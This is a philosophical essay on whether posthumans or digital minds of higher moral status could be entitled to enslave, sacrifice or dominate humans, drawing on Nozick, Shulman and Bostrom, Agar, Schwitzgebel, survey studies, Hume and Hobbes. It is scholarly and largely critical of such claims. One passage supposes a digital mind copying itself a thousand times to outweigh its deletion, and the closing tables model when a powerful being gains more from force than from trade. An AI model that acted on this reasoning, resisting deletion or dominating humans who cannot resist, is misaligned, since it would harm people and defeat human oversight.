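Classical utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick objected that there could be a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, in which case the theory seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Schwitzgebel gives a milder version in *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), where the monster enjoys cookies so much that, on this theory, everyone should give it theirs. He adds that if robots could feel superhuman pleasure, it might be right under some moral systems for humans to impoverish or even torture themselves for the robots' benefit.

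The philosopher Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that a very large population, which is easy to imagine, would raise a similar problem. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that conscious computer minds could exceed humans in several other ways too. They distinguish a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from a "super-patient", which has superhuman moral status.

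Digital minds might have greater interests than humans partly because they could live on less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also run thousands of times faster than brains and so fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. They might feel more intense pleasure too. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance.

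Some of these advantages would give a posthuman little reason to enslave anyone. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars. On some theories of well-being, such a mind would be doing extremely well, but nobody could make it better off by working for it. Human labour could increase total well-being only by helping to create more such minds.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to conflate one mind whose interests outweigh those of humans with many minds whose interests do so only when combined. A single mind that gained immense joy from each hour of human labour would be a utility monster in Nozick's sense, whereas a billion minds that each gained a little would be more like an ordinary majority. Most people deny that a majority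 may enslave a minority, even when the majority's combined gains are larger.

Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if humans were no longer useful, though they don't recommend this. By this reasoning, slavery would make sense only while human labour was worth more than the resources needed to keep humans alive. Posthumans with good machines might have no use for human workers but still want humans' land and energy.

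### Forced labour in numbers

An invented example shows what would have to be true for greater interests to justify slavery. Suppose 100 humans live alongside 10 posthumans who could force the humans to work for them, and everyone's welfare can be measured on a common scale. The last column of the table adds up the square root of each person's welfare instead of the welfare itself.

| | Each human | Each posthuman | Total welfare | Total of square roots |
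|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans free | 49 | 400 | 8,900 | 900 |
| Humans forced to work | 16 | 900 | 10,600 | 700 |

Under forced labour, the humans lose 100 × 33 = 3,300 units of welfare and the posthumans gain 10 × 500 = 5,000, so total welfare rises by 1,700. If these were the only two options, a classical utilitarian would have to choose forced labour. Every unit of welfare counts equally, whoever has it, so the result doesn't depend on posthumans having a higher status.

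Posthumans would usually have other options, however, such as paying volunteers. If that left each human at 55 and each posthuman at 850, the total would be 5,500 + 8,500 = 14,000, well above the total under forced labour. A utilitarian defender of slavery has to show that it is better than every available alternative, including paid labour and machines. This would be difficult, though not impossible, because posthumans are supposed to be extremely good at solving problems and could probably find a better alternative.

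The result also changes if rights limit what anyone may do to increase the total. Nozick himself treated rights as such constraints. If each human has a right not to be forced to work, the posthumans' gain of 5,000 does not justify taking her freedom, just as a thief cannot justify stealing a car by showing that he enjoys it more than its owner did. If gains could override the right only when they exceeded 100 times the losses, the posthumans would need to gain more than 330,000 in total, or 33,000 each.

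A real utility monster could gain enough to override any limit set purely by the size of the gain. A defender of rights can reply that the kind of benefit also matters. Preventing many deaths might justify conscripting someone for a day, but no amount of extra pleasure would. Most people already reason this way about punishment. They would not let a court jail an innocent man to entertain a television audience, however large.

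Another view gives priority to the worse off, so that a gain matters more when the person who receives it has less. One simple way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare levels. Lowering a human from 49 to 16 lowers the square root from 7 to 4, a loss of 3, while raising a posthuman from 400 to 900 raises the square root from 20 to 30, a gain of 10. With 100 humans and 10 posthumans, the total loss is 300 and the total gain is 100, so forced labour makes things worse.

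Priority of this kind makes forced labour harder to justify but does not rule it out. If each posthuman's welfare rose above 2,500, its square root would rise by more than 30, so the 10 posthumans would together gain more than the 300 that the humans lost. Priority could also favour posthumans directly, since a posthuman in terrible pain might be worse off than any human.

Diminishing returns affect how much welfare someone gets from a resource. They are often confused with priority, which concerns how much that welfare matters. Suppose the posthumans' machines already supply them with as many goods as human workers could, and a second batch of goods adds only half as much welfare as the first. Human labour would then give each posthuman 250 units of welfare instead of 500, or 2,500 in total. That is less than the 3,300 the humans would lose, so even a classical utilitarian would free them.

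A person with a thousand dinners gets little from another one. Among humans, such diminishing returns are a good reason to think that the rich should not take from the poor, but they are less reliable protection against posthumans. A digital mind can spend extra money on running faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefits to grow almost in proportion to the spending until the hardware approaches its technical limits. After a thousand years of experience, a digital mind might get just as much from the next thousand.

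### Agar's objection to Hughes

Hughes hopes that posthumans and humans will be fellow citizens with equal rights as persons. Agar criticises this hope in a chapter of *Humanity's End* (2010). According to *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a blog post about the chapter, he doubts that moral philosophers' ideals usually govern how societies behave. He also argues that even posthumans who reasoned well about ethics might treat humans badly, because equal citizenship could conflict with the moral theory they adopted.

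One theory he considers is the philosopher Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength. Singer thinks a human has more preferences than a donkey because she has greater cognitive powers and more imagination. He strongly opposes cruelty to animals but accepts that some experiments on them might be justified when every option harms someone and the experiment does the most good overall.

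Agar suggests that posthumans could reason about humans in the same way. Posthumans might have many more preferences than humans and might conscript them to test medical treatments. He also discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that posthumans will spread their uploaded minds through the universe and use all available matter. That would include human bodies, so posthumans might upload people against their will.

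Agar admits that this may be fanciful, because humans, unlike laboratory animals, can object in moral language and fight back. But he worries that posthumans would be such sophisticated moral reasoners that human appeals would not move them. An appeal can be sound without being sophisticated, though. "I do not consent" is easy to understand, and if posthumans understood it better than humans do, they would have no excuse for ignoring it.

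Hughes's best reply is that equal citizenship limits which preferences a society may satisfy. A person's rights to her body and her freedom would come first, and the government would compare preferences only when choosing among policies that respected those rights. Democracies already do something like this. A woman with a dozen passionate causes and a neighbour who mostly wants to be left alone have one vote each. Nobody proposes conscripting the neighbour for medical research on the grounds that he has fewer plans for the future.

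This reply would mean rejecting preference utilitarianism as a complete guide to what is right. Hughes could no longer justify a policy simply by showing that it satisfied the most preferences, even if it would bring enormous benefits. He could instead defend rights as rules that tend to maximise satisfaction in the long run, since people who fear conscription are hard to live alongside and may rebel. But that defence depends on conscription causing such fear and resistance. If posthumans could conscript a few humans secretly and painlessly, the benefits might outweigh the harms, and the rights would then not protect those humans.

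### Minds that copy and merge

Theories that add up welfare have difficulty with utility monsters. Individual rights seem to be a good answer, but they depend on stable persons who can be counted. Schwitzgebel argued in a 2015 post that "fission/fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will, would therefore cause trouble for theories based on individual rights. He develops the point in *Strange Intelligence* (2026).

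Friedman's example of an artificial intelligence with ten thousand voting copies showed how equal votes could leave humans outnumbered. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the paper, finds that the obvious remedies cause other problems. He imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million copies of himself just before an election. Making the copies wait seven years to vote, as immigrants may have to wait for citizenship, would only delay the problem. Even if each artificial person could divide just once a year, the population could double each year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Refusing the copies citizenship altogether would create a class of adults with no say in how they were governed.

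The same problem arises with money. Suppose a government shares 100,000 units a year equally among 1,000 humans. Each gets 100 and needs 50 to live. Then one digital mind copies itself until there are 9,000 digital minds, and each of the 10,000 citizens now gets 10. A digital mind that needs only 1 can live well on that, but the humans starve. This happens even though the government treats every citizen equally and nobody has ranked the humans lower or taken anything from them by force.

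Deciding what an equal share is becomes even harder if minds can merge or run at different speeds. If a thousand copies vote and then combine into a single mind the next morning, it is unclear whether they were a thousand citizens or one citizen with a thousand votes. Schwitzgebel also asks about minds that run at a tenth of human speed. They might have a tenth as many experiences in a year, but it is not obvious that they should get a tenth of a vote or a prison sentence ten times as long.

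These puzzles are less of a problem for a right not to be enslaved than for a right to a share, because a million new citizens can all have a duty not to own a particular woman without making her any less free. The number of copies would matter only if saving enough lives could justify overriding her right. In that case, a digital mind facing deletion could copy itself a thousand times and claim that a thousand lives were at stake. Schwitzgebel thinks the death of a day-old copy seems much less tragic than an ordinary human death, and that it becomes more serious as the copy develops a life of its own. That is a good reason not to count every new copy as a full life in such an emergency.

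Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that copied itself might have to divide its vote among the copies or leave a deposit to pay for their needs. They argue that such rules need not discriminate against digital minds, because humans would probably adopt them for themselves if they could produce a baby every few minutes. Asking whether humans would accept the same rule in that situation is a useful way to distinguish rules about copying from rules designed to subordinate digital minds.

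Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who cared only about total welfare would lose very little by agreeing. Humans might also do well if digital minds made the world much richer. In a world a million times as wealthy as today's, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times everything humans now have. Posthumans could therefore have nearly everything without owning anybody, even if their claims to resources are much stronger. Shulman and Bostrom admit that making sure the stronger side kept the agreement would be harder.

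### How far human interests could fall

Humans may be too quick to reject theories that demand sacrifices from them. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on animals, machines and ethics, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that several widely held principles, combined with plausible scientific claims, would sharply lower the priority of human interests. One principle is that a being deserves concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If the average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, the world's insects, which number about 10<sup>19</sup>, would together count for as much as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, more than a thousand times the number alive.

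People who reject this arithmetic may still face a similar conclusion. Many philosophers think that a being deserves at least equal rights if it can consciously reason about what to do as well as humans can. If engineers build a great many such beings and their interests conflict with ours, equal rights could leave humans with very little. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong share McMahan's distrust of the idea that humans have just passed the last threshold of moral status, and call it "suspiciously self-serving".

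Some of the futures Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe resemble forced labour. Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, one of the books under review, suggests that humans might one day have to live mainly in the service of others. The two philosophers ask whether this could mean humans living modestly as janitors on a planet covered with computers that had a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. On a simple calculation of expected value, the computers would count as a trillion such minds, more than a hundred times the present human population.

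The principle behind this calculation favours whoever can gain the most, so it would not give posthumans any special authority over humans. A posthuman that made humans work for it on these grounds would also have to work for any beings that could benefit more from its labour, including insects if they had more at stake in total.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain principles imply that human interests should have a much lower priority, but they do not claim that this conclusion is true. One is tempted to accept it, and the other would rather reject or qualify the principles. Both acknowledge that a reader could find the conclusion absurd enough to show that something is wrong with the premises.

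People can reject the principles for reasons other than self-interest. Suppose some humans were naturally joyful and others were mildly depressed, and the joyful would gain more from having slaves than the depressed would lose by being enslaved. Most people would still condemn the arrangement, including many joyful people who stood to benefit from it. These joyful people would be judging against their own interests, so their judgement is better evidence than a human's objection to being enslaved by a posthuman. It suggests that a larger gain does not by itself entitle anyone to another person's labour. Humans have less reason to trust their judgements about animals, since they benefit from giving animals' interests little weight.

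## Whether a higher status would include a right to enslave or sacrifice

Even if the doubts about post-persons are mistaken and some posthumans have a higher moral status than any human, that status might not permit them to own or sacrifice humans. Most people would rescue a child from a fire before a cat, but it does not follow that they may experiment on the cat.

Agar argues that a higher status would permit the sacrifice of humans. He sets aside the science-fiction story in which superior beings victimise people. He imagines a society in which post-persons and mere persons live together after an orderly transition, and post-persons treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. He thinks mere persons would still lose a great deal.

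### Emergencies and opportunities

In what Agar calls a supreme emergency, sacrificing individuals prevents a disaster, as with the reactor workers. In a supreme opportunity, it secures a large benefit. He doubts that emergencies alone would harm humans much. Post-persons might sacrifice a human when somebody had to die, but such occasions are rare, and faster scientific progress might make up for the extra risk.

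Opportunities to benefit from sacrificing beings of lower status arise all the time. Humans eat animals because meat is tasty and nourishing, and perform painful and lethal experiments on them to learn about human diseases. Medical researchers use monkeys because monkeys are closely related to humans. Agar points out that if post-persons descended from humans and had diseases of their own, humans could be ideal subjects for their experiments. He adds that cleverer beings find uses for things that others overlook, so post-persons might want human brains and bodies for purposes nobody can now foresee.

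A right to enslave would have to be justified by the opportunities slavery would create for post-persons, since planters did not buy slaves to avert disasters. If a dam were about to burst, post-persons might be justified in making everyone nearby fill sandbags, but that would be conscription rather than slavery. It would end when the danger passed, and it would not entitle anyone to sell the workers or keep their children.

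The distinction is less clear in medicine. A drug that cures a fatal disease prevents deaths, so a lethal experiment that leads to the drug could count as a response to an emergency. Yet many people who would sacrifice the reactor workers would not let doctors kill healthy patients to develop a drug, even if the drug saved more people than the experiments killed. Perhaps urgency matters, or the size of the disaster, or the fact that the doctors need their victims' bodies. Agar's argument requires only that post-persons may do things to humans in a laboratory that humans may not do to one another, so it does not depend on exactly where the distinction is drawn.

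### What protects persons from sacrifice

Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person to benefit other people. The first is that persons are protected because they are capable of practical reason. Creating post-persons would not deprive any human of that capacity, so humans would keep their protection. The second is that persons are protected because they have the highest status of all the beings involved. If the second is right, humans would lose their protection against being used for post-persons' benefit as soon as post-persons existed.

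He favours the rank explanation on inductive grounds. It seems acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits, and to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases. In both cases, something of lower status is sacrificed to benefit something of higher status, so he infers that it would also be acceptable for post-persons to sacrifice humans.

But the capacity explanation fits these examples just as well. Carrots and monkeys rank below those who benefit, and they also lack the practical reason that protects persons. Choosing between the explanations requires a case where they lead to different conclusions.

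| Sacrifice | Capacity explanation | Rank explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A carrot for a rabbit | Allowed | Allowed |
| A monkey for humans | Allowed | Allowed |
| A pig for other pigs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A human for other humans | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A human for post-persons | Forbidden | Allowed |

The last case is the one in dispute, so it can't serve as evidence, but the case of the pigs can. When only pigs are involved, no one present ranks above them. If being the highest-ranked beings present were enough for protection, it would be as wrong to sacrifice a pig for other pigs as to sacrifice a human for other humans, which few people believe.

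Agar could reply that protection requires both practical reason and top rank, which would fit every case people already agree about. But a lack of practical reason is enough to explain why the carrot and the monkey have no protection, so those examples give no reason to add a requirement about rank.

The rank explanation also has the odd consequence that whether a killing wrongs the victim can depend on who benefits from it. Suppose a researcher kills a woman to develop a drug. On this explanation, he wrongs her if the drug is for another human but not if it is for a post-person with the same disease, even though she has the same plans for her life and loses just as much in both cases.

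Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that if the difference in status were small, it might matter only in emergencies. Agar expects a large difference, because the gaps between rocks and sheep and between sheep and persons have large consequences. In his language school example, introductory and intermediate classes teach very different things even though the best beginner knows almost as much as the weakest intermediate student. He thinks that if post-persons are in a separate class from persons, the treatment appropriate to each will probably differ just as much. But the gap between sheep and persons is large partly because sheep cannot reason about what to do. If both kinds of beings can reason about what to do, the gap between them might have much smaller consequences.

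### Experiments on sacrificing a few to save many

*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten psychological studies, with 4,662 participants, of what people think about cases like that of the pigs. The title comes from a slogan that Robert Nozick discussed without fully endorsing. It means that one may harm animals whenever this does more good than harm overall, but humans have rights against being used this way.

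In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Participants rated infecting them from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The average rating was 2.85 when the story was about humans, and between 4.33 and 4.85 when it was about pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. Sixty-five per cent said that killing ten humans was never right, however many other humans it saved, while 25 per cent said the same about pigs.

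Another study varied who died and who benefited. Its 142 participants answered four short questions about killing ten individuals to save 100. The table gives the percentage who considered each choice right.

| | To save 100 humans | To save 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans | 51.4 | 4.2 |
| Kill 10 pigs | 85.9 | 80.3 |

Most participants would kill pigs to save other pigs, and the share rose by less than six percentage points when those saved were humans. Pigs therefore had little protection even when those saved ranked no higher than they did, which counts against the rank explanation, at least as an account of how people judge such cases. The top row is less reassuring for humans, because participants' willingness to kill humans depended heavily on how much they valued those who would be saved. If they thought post-persons mattered more than humans, more of them might accept killing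 ten humans to save 100 post-persons. Caviola and colleagues note that the questions were brief and may not have made clear whether the ten would have died anyway.

In the study closest to Agar's medical example, Caviola and colleagues told 200 students on the Oxford campus about planned research on 50 human infants or 50 young pigs. The research would be painful but do no lasting damage, and it would help thousands of sick individuals of the same species. Students rated how justified it was on a seven-point scale, giving the pig experiment an average of 5.39 and the infant experiment 4.34. When invited to write arguments for a group campaigning against the research, 38 per cent did so for infants and 19 per cent for pigs. Both the research and the campaign were fictitious. Even the infant experiment scored slightly above the midpoint, so people may be more willing to use humans for medical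 benefits than Agar assumes, at least when the harm is temporary and the benefits are very large.

The researchers conclude that people give humans strong protection, animals weaker protection, and even objects a little. If people extended this pattern upwards, humans would keep the protection of their own level when post-persons arrived. But saving a post-person would count for more than saving a human, so sacrificing a human could be justified by saving fewer post-persons than humans, as in McMahan's hypothetical figures.

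One study came closer to the question of unfamiliar persons by asking 625 people about "Atlans", imaginary extraterrestrials in the same vaccine dilemma. Some participants read that Atlans had language, culture and long-term plans, and others that they acted purely on impulse and instinct. The average rating for killing ten to save 100 was about 3.9 for the advanced Atlans and 4.4 for the simple ones, so mental capacity had some effect. Whether Atlans could feel pleasure and pain had no detectable effect. The advanced Atlans would count as persons on most accounts, yet they received much less protection than humans had in the first study, although comparisons between separate samples are rough. If posthumans were equally partial to their own kind, they might undervalue humans in the same way.

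### Whether our treatment of animals is a good precedent

Even unanimous survey results would not show what posthumans are morally permitted to do. Kahane and Caviola say in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* that such findings cannot prove a moral theory false or unjustified. But if a theory's supporters claim that it matches common sense, the findings can show that it does not.

Some evidence also supports McMahan's suspicion that self-interest or favouritism lies behind the belief that humans rank above all animals. In a study of 257 people that Kahane and Caviola describe, those who favoured humans merely because of their species also tended to have more racist and sexist attitudes. The correlations were moderate, at 0.32 and 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another study, researchers asked 249 children aged six to ten and 224 adults whom they would save from death. Sixty-one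 per cent of the adults chose one human over 100 dogs, while 71 per cent of the children chose the dogs. The children rated the animals' mental abilities much as the adults did, so different views of dogs' intelligence probably don't explain the result. Kahane and Caviola suspect that people become more dismissive of animals as they grow up partly to reconcile themselves to eating meat.

They think that people who had corrected for these biases would see a considerably smaller difference in status between humans and animals, though they do not conclude that the two are equals. Agar's induction uses the step from animals to humans as a model for the step from humans to post-persons, and a smaller difference would make it a poor model.

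Some philosophers reject the precedent. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* derives a view of animals from Kant's moral philosophy and concludes that it is wrong to perform painful, invasive or fatal experiments on them, and that "we have no right to do it". If so, Agar's example of the rhesus monkeys shows only that powerful beings often wrong weaker ones, and a post-person could not use it to justify experiments on humans.

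People who accept animal experiments need not accept Agar's conclusion either. They may think the experiments are permissible because monkeys cannot reason about what to do or ask for a justification, while humans can do both. Only someone who thinks humans may use animals simply because humans are superior would have trouble objecting if a superior being used humans.

### From sacrifice to slavery

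As the reactor case shows, a right to sacrifice humans on certain occasions would not amount to a right to own them. Ownership gives a master continuing authority over a slave, even for routine chores such as cleaning floors.

Slavery also seems wrong because it overrides a person's capacity to govern her own life, a reason that has little to do with rank. An owner decides where a slave lives, what work she does and perhaps whether she may keep her children, although the slave could make these decisions herself. If this is why slavery is wrong, it would be just as wrong after post-persons arrived, because their arrival would not make a slave any less able to plan for next year or to understand what she loses when someone sells her.

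Slavery can be wrong even when the master does not mistake an equal for an inferior. Imagine a tyrant who assigns masters and slaves by lottery. One master freely admits that his slave is his equal in every way and merely had worse luck, but he has still taken over another man's life. We are supposing that humans really do have a lower status than post-persons, so a post-person who enslaved them would not be making the mistake that human slaveholders make. That alone would not make the enslavement permissible.

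Humans can plan their lives and ask an owner to justify selling them. Horses can do neither, although they make choices such as where to graze, and most people think it acceptable to own them. A post-person might see human choices as equally limited. But a post-person who denied that humans have these two abilities would be claiming that humans are not persons at all, which is a different claim from saying that post-persons rank above them.

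In another study, Caviola and colleagues asked 557 participants whether it was acceptable to own a human, a pig or a chair, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were 1.43 for humans, 5.76 for pigs and 6.47 for chairs. They were lower, at 3.16 and 4.95, when participants were asked whether someone could kill a pig or destroy a chair simply because of a strong personal preference. Participants therefore found owning a pig almost as acceptable as owning a chair, but on average did not think an owner could kill a pig for that reason alone.

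A post-person who saw humans as these participants saw pigs might consider itself a responsible owner. It would feed its humans, avoid needless cruelty and never doubt its right to own them. Some slaveholding societies have restricted how masters could treat slaves without questioning slavery itself. The survey can't settle whether such ownership would be legitimate, because the only persons in its questions were ordinary humans, and the only higher-ranking owners were humans who owned pigs.

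### Unequal intelligence and equal rights

Large differences in intelligence do not give some humans a right to own others. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people's persons or property. A brilliant physicist may have a better claim to a university post than a less able candidate, but this does not entitle her to that candidate's unpaid labour.

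This comparison shows that greater intelligence alone does not justify slavery. But Newton had no higher moral status than his servants, and we are supposing that post-persons have a higher status than humans. If Newton had no right to own his servants only because they were his moral equals, the comparison doesn't show that post-persons would have no right to own humans. If he had no right to own them because they had their own lives to lead, post-persons would have no right to own humans either, since humans also have their own lives to lead. The lottery example suggests that this is at least part of the reason.

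The comparison also fails for a more practical reason, which is that Newton was not better than everyone else at everything. He lost a great deal of money in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, for example. Brilliant people are often wrong about how others should live, which is one reason not to put them in charge. Post-persons, by contrast, might be better than humans at every kind of judgement, including judgements about what would make a human happy. At most, that would support making them guardians of humans, which would not give them a right to own humans.

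People with severe intellectual disabilities might seem a closer comparison, because the gap in ability is greater. Courts appoint guardians for some people who cannot manage their own affairs, but the guardian does not own them. Most people would be appalled at the idea of owning them, though perhaps at least partly because they are human. When Caviola and colleagues gave 233 people the vaccine dilemma, the average rating was 3.47 for killing severely cognitively impaired patients and 4.43 for killing chimpanzees, although participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and rational. A post-person might not share this concern for the human species, and the argument from self-government would not apply to humans who are not persons.

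### Whether to create post-persons

Agar concludes that nobody should create post-persons, even if they would always act rightly. He describes them as especially needy in a moral sense, because their needs would take precedence over those of humans. But nobody has a duty to create them, and they would have no needs to meet if they were never created.

Agar argues that humans would have a complaint even if post-persons harmed them only when morality allowed it. A human whom post-persons chose for an experiment, for example, could complain about the people who had decided to create post-persons. Agar compares this to a case in which climate change causes shortages and governments divide the remaining food and land perfectly fairly. People who still go hungry have no complaint against the governments, but they do have one against those who caused the shortage.

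Agar does not claim to be certain that post-persons are possible or that they would be bad for humans. He thinks the consequences would be so bad that even a moderate probability makes it wrong not to try to prevent them. Suppose, using invented figures, that radical enhancement had a one-in-two chance of producing post-persons and that the rank explanation had a one-in-five chance of being correct. The chance that enhancement would expose the remaining humans to lawful use in experiments would then be one in ten, which many people would consider too high. Someone can therefore doubt Agar's explanation and still take his warning seriously. If the rank explanation had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being correct, the combined risk would be one in 200. Agar's conclusion is broader in one respect than the treaty bioconservatives have proposed, because it would rule out any cognitive enhancement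 that risked creating post-persons, including enhancement of adults.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Humans would become more liable to permissible harm, which he calls a "meta-harm". Someone could suffer this even if no post-person ever harmed her, but he thinks benefits might leave her no worse off overall.

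Agar thinks such compensation is unlikely. Research on rhesus monkeys may lead to treatments for Parkinson's disease, but people would object vigorously if a doctor put a monkey ahead of human patients on a waiting list. They would also expect builders to use new techniques to house needy humans before making stimulating enclosures for sheep. He infers that post-persons would probably help humans only after meeting all their own needs, so humans would have to hope there was enough for everyone.

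According to Douglas, this inference conflicts with Agar's assumption that post-persons never mistreat humans. Because people often mistreat animals, the relevant comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only in morally justified ways, rather than with animals' present condition. Whether animals would be worse off in that world than in one without people depends on how much compensation morality requires for harming them, which Agar does not discuss.

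This is a good objection, but it does not remove all of Agar's evidence. Many people think it is right to treat human patients before monkeys, so a post-person who put humans last might also be acting rightly. But being last in the queue may matter little once a treatment exists and is cheap to copy. Suppose a million humans live among post-persons who kill ten of them a year in experiments. If the resulting medicines prevented 5,000 human deaths a year, almost every human would have a better chance of surviving than before. The arrangement could compensate people in advance for their greater liability to sacrifice, although it would do little for the ten who were killed. It would also not show that killing them was permissible, because a benefit to other people does not establish the victims' consent.

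Even uncompensated losses to humans might not make it wrong to create post-persons. Douglas imagines a world with all the sentient animals that now exist but no persons. A godlike observer must decide whether to add persons, who would make life worse for the other animals but would often have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that creating them would be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives than humans, and the value of those lives could outweigh the harm to the humans who remained.

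Everyone who considers this example is a person and may be glad that the imaginary observer has a reason to create persons, but the animals might not be. People also disagree about whether the prospect of a good life gives anyone a reason to create the being who would live it. If it doesn't, there is nothing to weigh against the harm to existing humans, and even if it does, the size of the harm still matters. Most people accept that a second child will leave the first with less of her parents' attention, but would not allow the parents to sell the first child's kidney to pay for fertility treatment. Creating post-persons might be more like having the second child if humans kept their protection except in rare emergencies, but it would be closer to selling the kidney if post-persons could use humans whenever the benefits were large enough.

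Douglas thinks the case for post-persons could be stronger if people became post-persons themselves. If they remained the same individuals, the change would benefit them, partly by making them less liable to be sacrificed. But if the rank explanation were correct, the first people to change would expose everyone else to a new danger. Those who wanted to remain human would then have a strong reason to change too. If they used the freedom to refuse enhancement that Bostrom promises in the FAQ, they would lose their protection.

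## Whether justice binds those who need nothing from us

Posthumans might deny that they owe humans justice without claiming a higher moral status. On one long-standing view, justice is an arrangement among beings who can help or hurt one another. Humans could then be full persons and still have no claim to justice if posthumans had nothing to gain or fear from them.

### Hume's weaker creatures

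In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice has authority only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means rules about property and promises. People need these rules because goods are scarce and most of us favour ourselves and our friends. If nature gave everyone everything they wanted, nobody would bother to claim property. The rules also lapse in a desperate shortage, and Hume thinks a shipwrecked man commits no crime by seizing whatever will save him, whoever owns it. He concludes that when circumstances make justice useless, people are no longer obliged to observe it.

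He then imagines a species living among humans that can reason but is too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they treat it. The laws of humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain people. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. Hume thinks the relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other" rather than a society, since a society requires some degree of equality.

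If humans were this weak compared with posthumans, Hume's view would give posthumans a liberty to own them but not to be cruel to them. A posthuman would act wrongly if it worked its humans to death, but it would do them no injustice by taking their farms and kindly telling them where to live. Whether anyone could live well on such terms is a separate question.

Hume's real examples are less reassuring for the powerful than his imaginary one. He thinks humans do stand in this relation to animals. But he says that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised "tempted" them to imagine the same relation there, and that they then abandoned humanity as well as justice. He adds that in many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together are strong enough to keep them there, he says, but women are usually charming and persuasive enough to break up the alliance.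 Powerful people are evidently poor judges of how helpless others are. The example of women also counts against Hume's theory, because it seems to make their claim to justice depend on their ability to divide men. If men had been more united, women would have been treated just as badly and, on this account, would have had no injustice to complain of.

Hume says that no inconvenience ever results from such complete power, but he must mean inconvenience to the masters. The creatures would benefit greatly from a right to keep their own food. If the "society" whose interests justice serves includes everyone who can reason, justice is especially useful when one side is helpless. Hume excludes the creatures because he thinks society requires rough equality, but their defenders would dispute that requirement.

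### Hobbes on irresistible power

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), also starts from equality. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies. In his state of nature, everyone's unlimited liberty extends "even to one another's body", so nobody is safe. Reason therefore requires each person to give up this liberty, but only if others will do the same, because anyone who gave it up alone would be exposed to attack.

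People accept these limits because they are dangerous to one another. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes argues that a man with irresistible power would have had nothing to fear from others, and so no reason not to rule them as he saw fit. Hobbes derives God's right to rule, and to afflict people who have done nothing wrong, from God's power and not from gratitude for having created them. In the Bible, when Job protests his innocence, God answers by pointing to his own power, not to any sin of Job's. The same reasoning would apply to a posthuman that nobody could resist.

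Irresistible power is a hard condition to meet, however. The first posthumans would be few, and however intelligent they were, they could still be poisoned or have their electricity cut off. Even much stronger posthumans might be vulnerable to one another, and humans could be useful allies in their conflicts. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2018), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that several superintelligences might find themselves in Hobbes's state of nature and accept a shared authority to escape it. He adds that it is unclear whether humans would benefit. Posthumans could make peace with one another and agree that each may keep the humans under its control.

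### Why a posthuman might refuse the bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier gave this approach its best-known modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He observes that when everyone directly pursues their own interest, they often all end up worse off than they need be. Two farmers who steal each other's crops, for example, both lose sleep guarding their fields. Gauthier understands morality as the constraints that rational people would agree to in order to avoid such outcomes. The people in his theory want to advance their own ends and take no interest in one another's. The political philosopher Margaret Moore explains that this starting point is attractive because nobody doubts that self-interest moves people, so it is clear why they would obey moral rules that serve it.

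A posthuman reasoning in this way would compare its prospects with and without an agreement to respect humans' rights. Agreement would be worthwhile only if the posthuman would gain more from trade than it would from force after subtracting its losses from human resistance. For example, if force would bring it 10 units a year before those losses and trade would bring it 4, agreement would be worthwhile only if the losses exceeded 6 units a year.

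| Humans' position | Cost of resistance | Net gain from force | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the posthuman | 12 | −2 | 4 |
| Weaker, but able to do damage | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Helpless | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The posthuman does better by trading than by using force as long as it would lose more than 6 units to human resistance. This can be true even if humans are not its equals. In the second row, they would lose any war, but trade is still better. When humans become helpless, force is better, even though they still have something to sell.

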